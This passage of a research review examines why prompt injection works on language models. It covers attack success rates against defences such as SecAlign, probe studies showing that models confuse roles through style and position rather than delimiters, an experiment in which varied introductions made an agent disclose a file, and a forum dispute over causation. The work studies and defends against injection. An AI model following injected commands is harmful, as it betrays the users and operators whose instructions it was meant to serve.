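GCG looks weak in this test. It succeeded only 3.2 per cent of the time against the model with ordinary fine-tuning, though it had succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time against SecAlign on a similar Llama model. Zhang and colleagues searched for one piece of text that would work across many prompts, which is harder than tailoring the text to each one. NeuExe succeeded 19.7 per cent of the time against ordinary fine-tuning, so its results are better evidence that limiting attention adds protection.

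### Style and role in models without markers

Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied models that mark the source of text only with delimiters. They put the same web text inside the delimiters of five roles (system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its answer) and trained a linear probe on these copies. Because only the delimiters differed, the probe could learn only their effect.

The probe nevertheless responded strongly to style. In a conversation about gardening, it assigned the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent without delimiters and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was inside user delimiters.

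Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models, using 200 real conversations. With the correct delimiters, the probes gave user-written text an average probability of 84 to 100 per cent of being user text. Putting the same text inside tool delimiters lowered that probability by only 3 to 12 points, to between 76 and 88 per cent.

Position had a similar effect on system text. The probe assigned a lower probability to the system role as the text moved further from the start, and adding system delimiters made no difference. This fits the start-of-text shortcut that Wang and colleagues inferred from behaviour.

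In a longer 2026 account, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell describe the delimiter as one signal among many. They add that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack from their study, but apparently without identifying roles correctly. If so, the models' developers have blocked one trigger without removing the shortcut.

These results are good evidence that delimiters and style affect the same part of a model's internal state. They don't show that the model has lost the delimiter information altogether, because a linear probe measures only one pattern in the activations and the model may record the labelled role in another.

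### The dispute over cause

Ye and colleagues also argue that injections succeed because the model confuses roles. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent disclose a file, they kept the injected command the same and varied the text that introduced it. They then grouped the attempts by how probable the probe rated it that the command was user text. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the lowest group and 70 per cent in the highest.

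Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, repeated parts of the study on one of the four models and described the results on the forum LessWrong. The main effects went in the same direction as in the original study, but Mogford objected that the probe might work like a thermometer, which can show who is ill without measuring the cause.

To find out, Mogford changed the model's activations along the direction that the probe reads, without changing the text. Attacks succeeded about as often as before. However, a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks also had hardly any effect, so the method was too weak to settle the question.

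Mogford then replaced the internal representation of successful attack text with that of a reworded version that usually failed. On 16 questions, the success rate fell from 75 to 25 per cent, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford withdrew an earlier conclusion that the probe's reading is only a by-product and left the question open. Some evidence still supports that conclusion. About 95 per cent of the difference between the two representations lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe predicted success poorly among texts in the same style.

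A co-author of the study replied in the comments that the probe does measure an effect of the model's internal role signal, not the signal itself. The co-author bases the causal claim on the experiment with 1,000 attempts, where the introductions changed both the probe's reading and the success rate, and considers it implausible that anything other than perceived role links the two.

That argument holds only if the introduction affects the response solely through perceived role. A sentence claiming that a command comes from the user might also make the command more persuasive in some other way, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. The embedding swap in *ASIDE* is a cleaner test because it changes the role signal without changing any text. It shows that role information can affect whether a model follows an injection, but the test covers only a model trained with that marker. It is still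 unclear whether confusion about roles explains most successful injections in ordinary models.

### Whether a marker is enough

A marker makes the intended cue available at every token, but training determines how much the model relies on it. The rotation shows that a model can learn to use a marker from ordinary instruction data. In that data, however, text marked as an instruction usually also reads like one, so a model can fit the examples by relying on the marker, the wording, or any mix of the two. This may be why many attacks still succeeded against models with the rotation.

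For the model to rely on the marker alone, training has to include examples where the marker and the wording disagree. Injected commands are one such case, because they read like instructions but carry the data marker. Wu and colleagues got much better results when they included them. The swapped examples of Wang and colleagues go further, since the same wording appears as both instruction and data, and only its source determines the right response.

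The limit on attention depends less on training, because it prevents the model from using untrusted text whatever the model has learned. That could suit an application that never needs the text's content. An assistant that summarises emails or scores CVs has to read the text without obeying it, and no marker has yet been shown to remove the shortcut in that setting. The most promising approach is probably to combine a marker that persists through the model's layers, such as the rotation, with training examples in which wording and source conflict.
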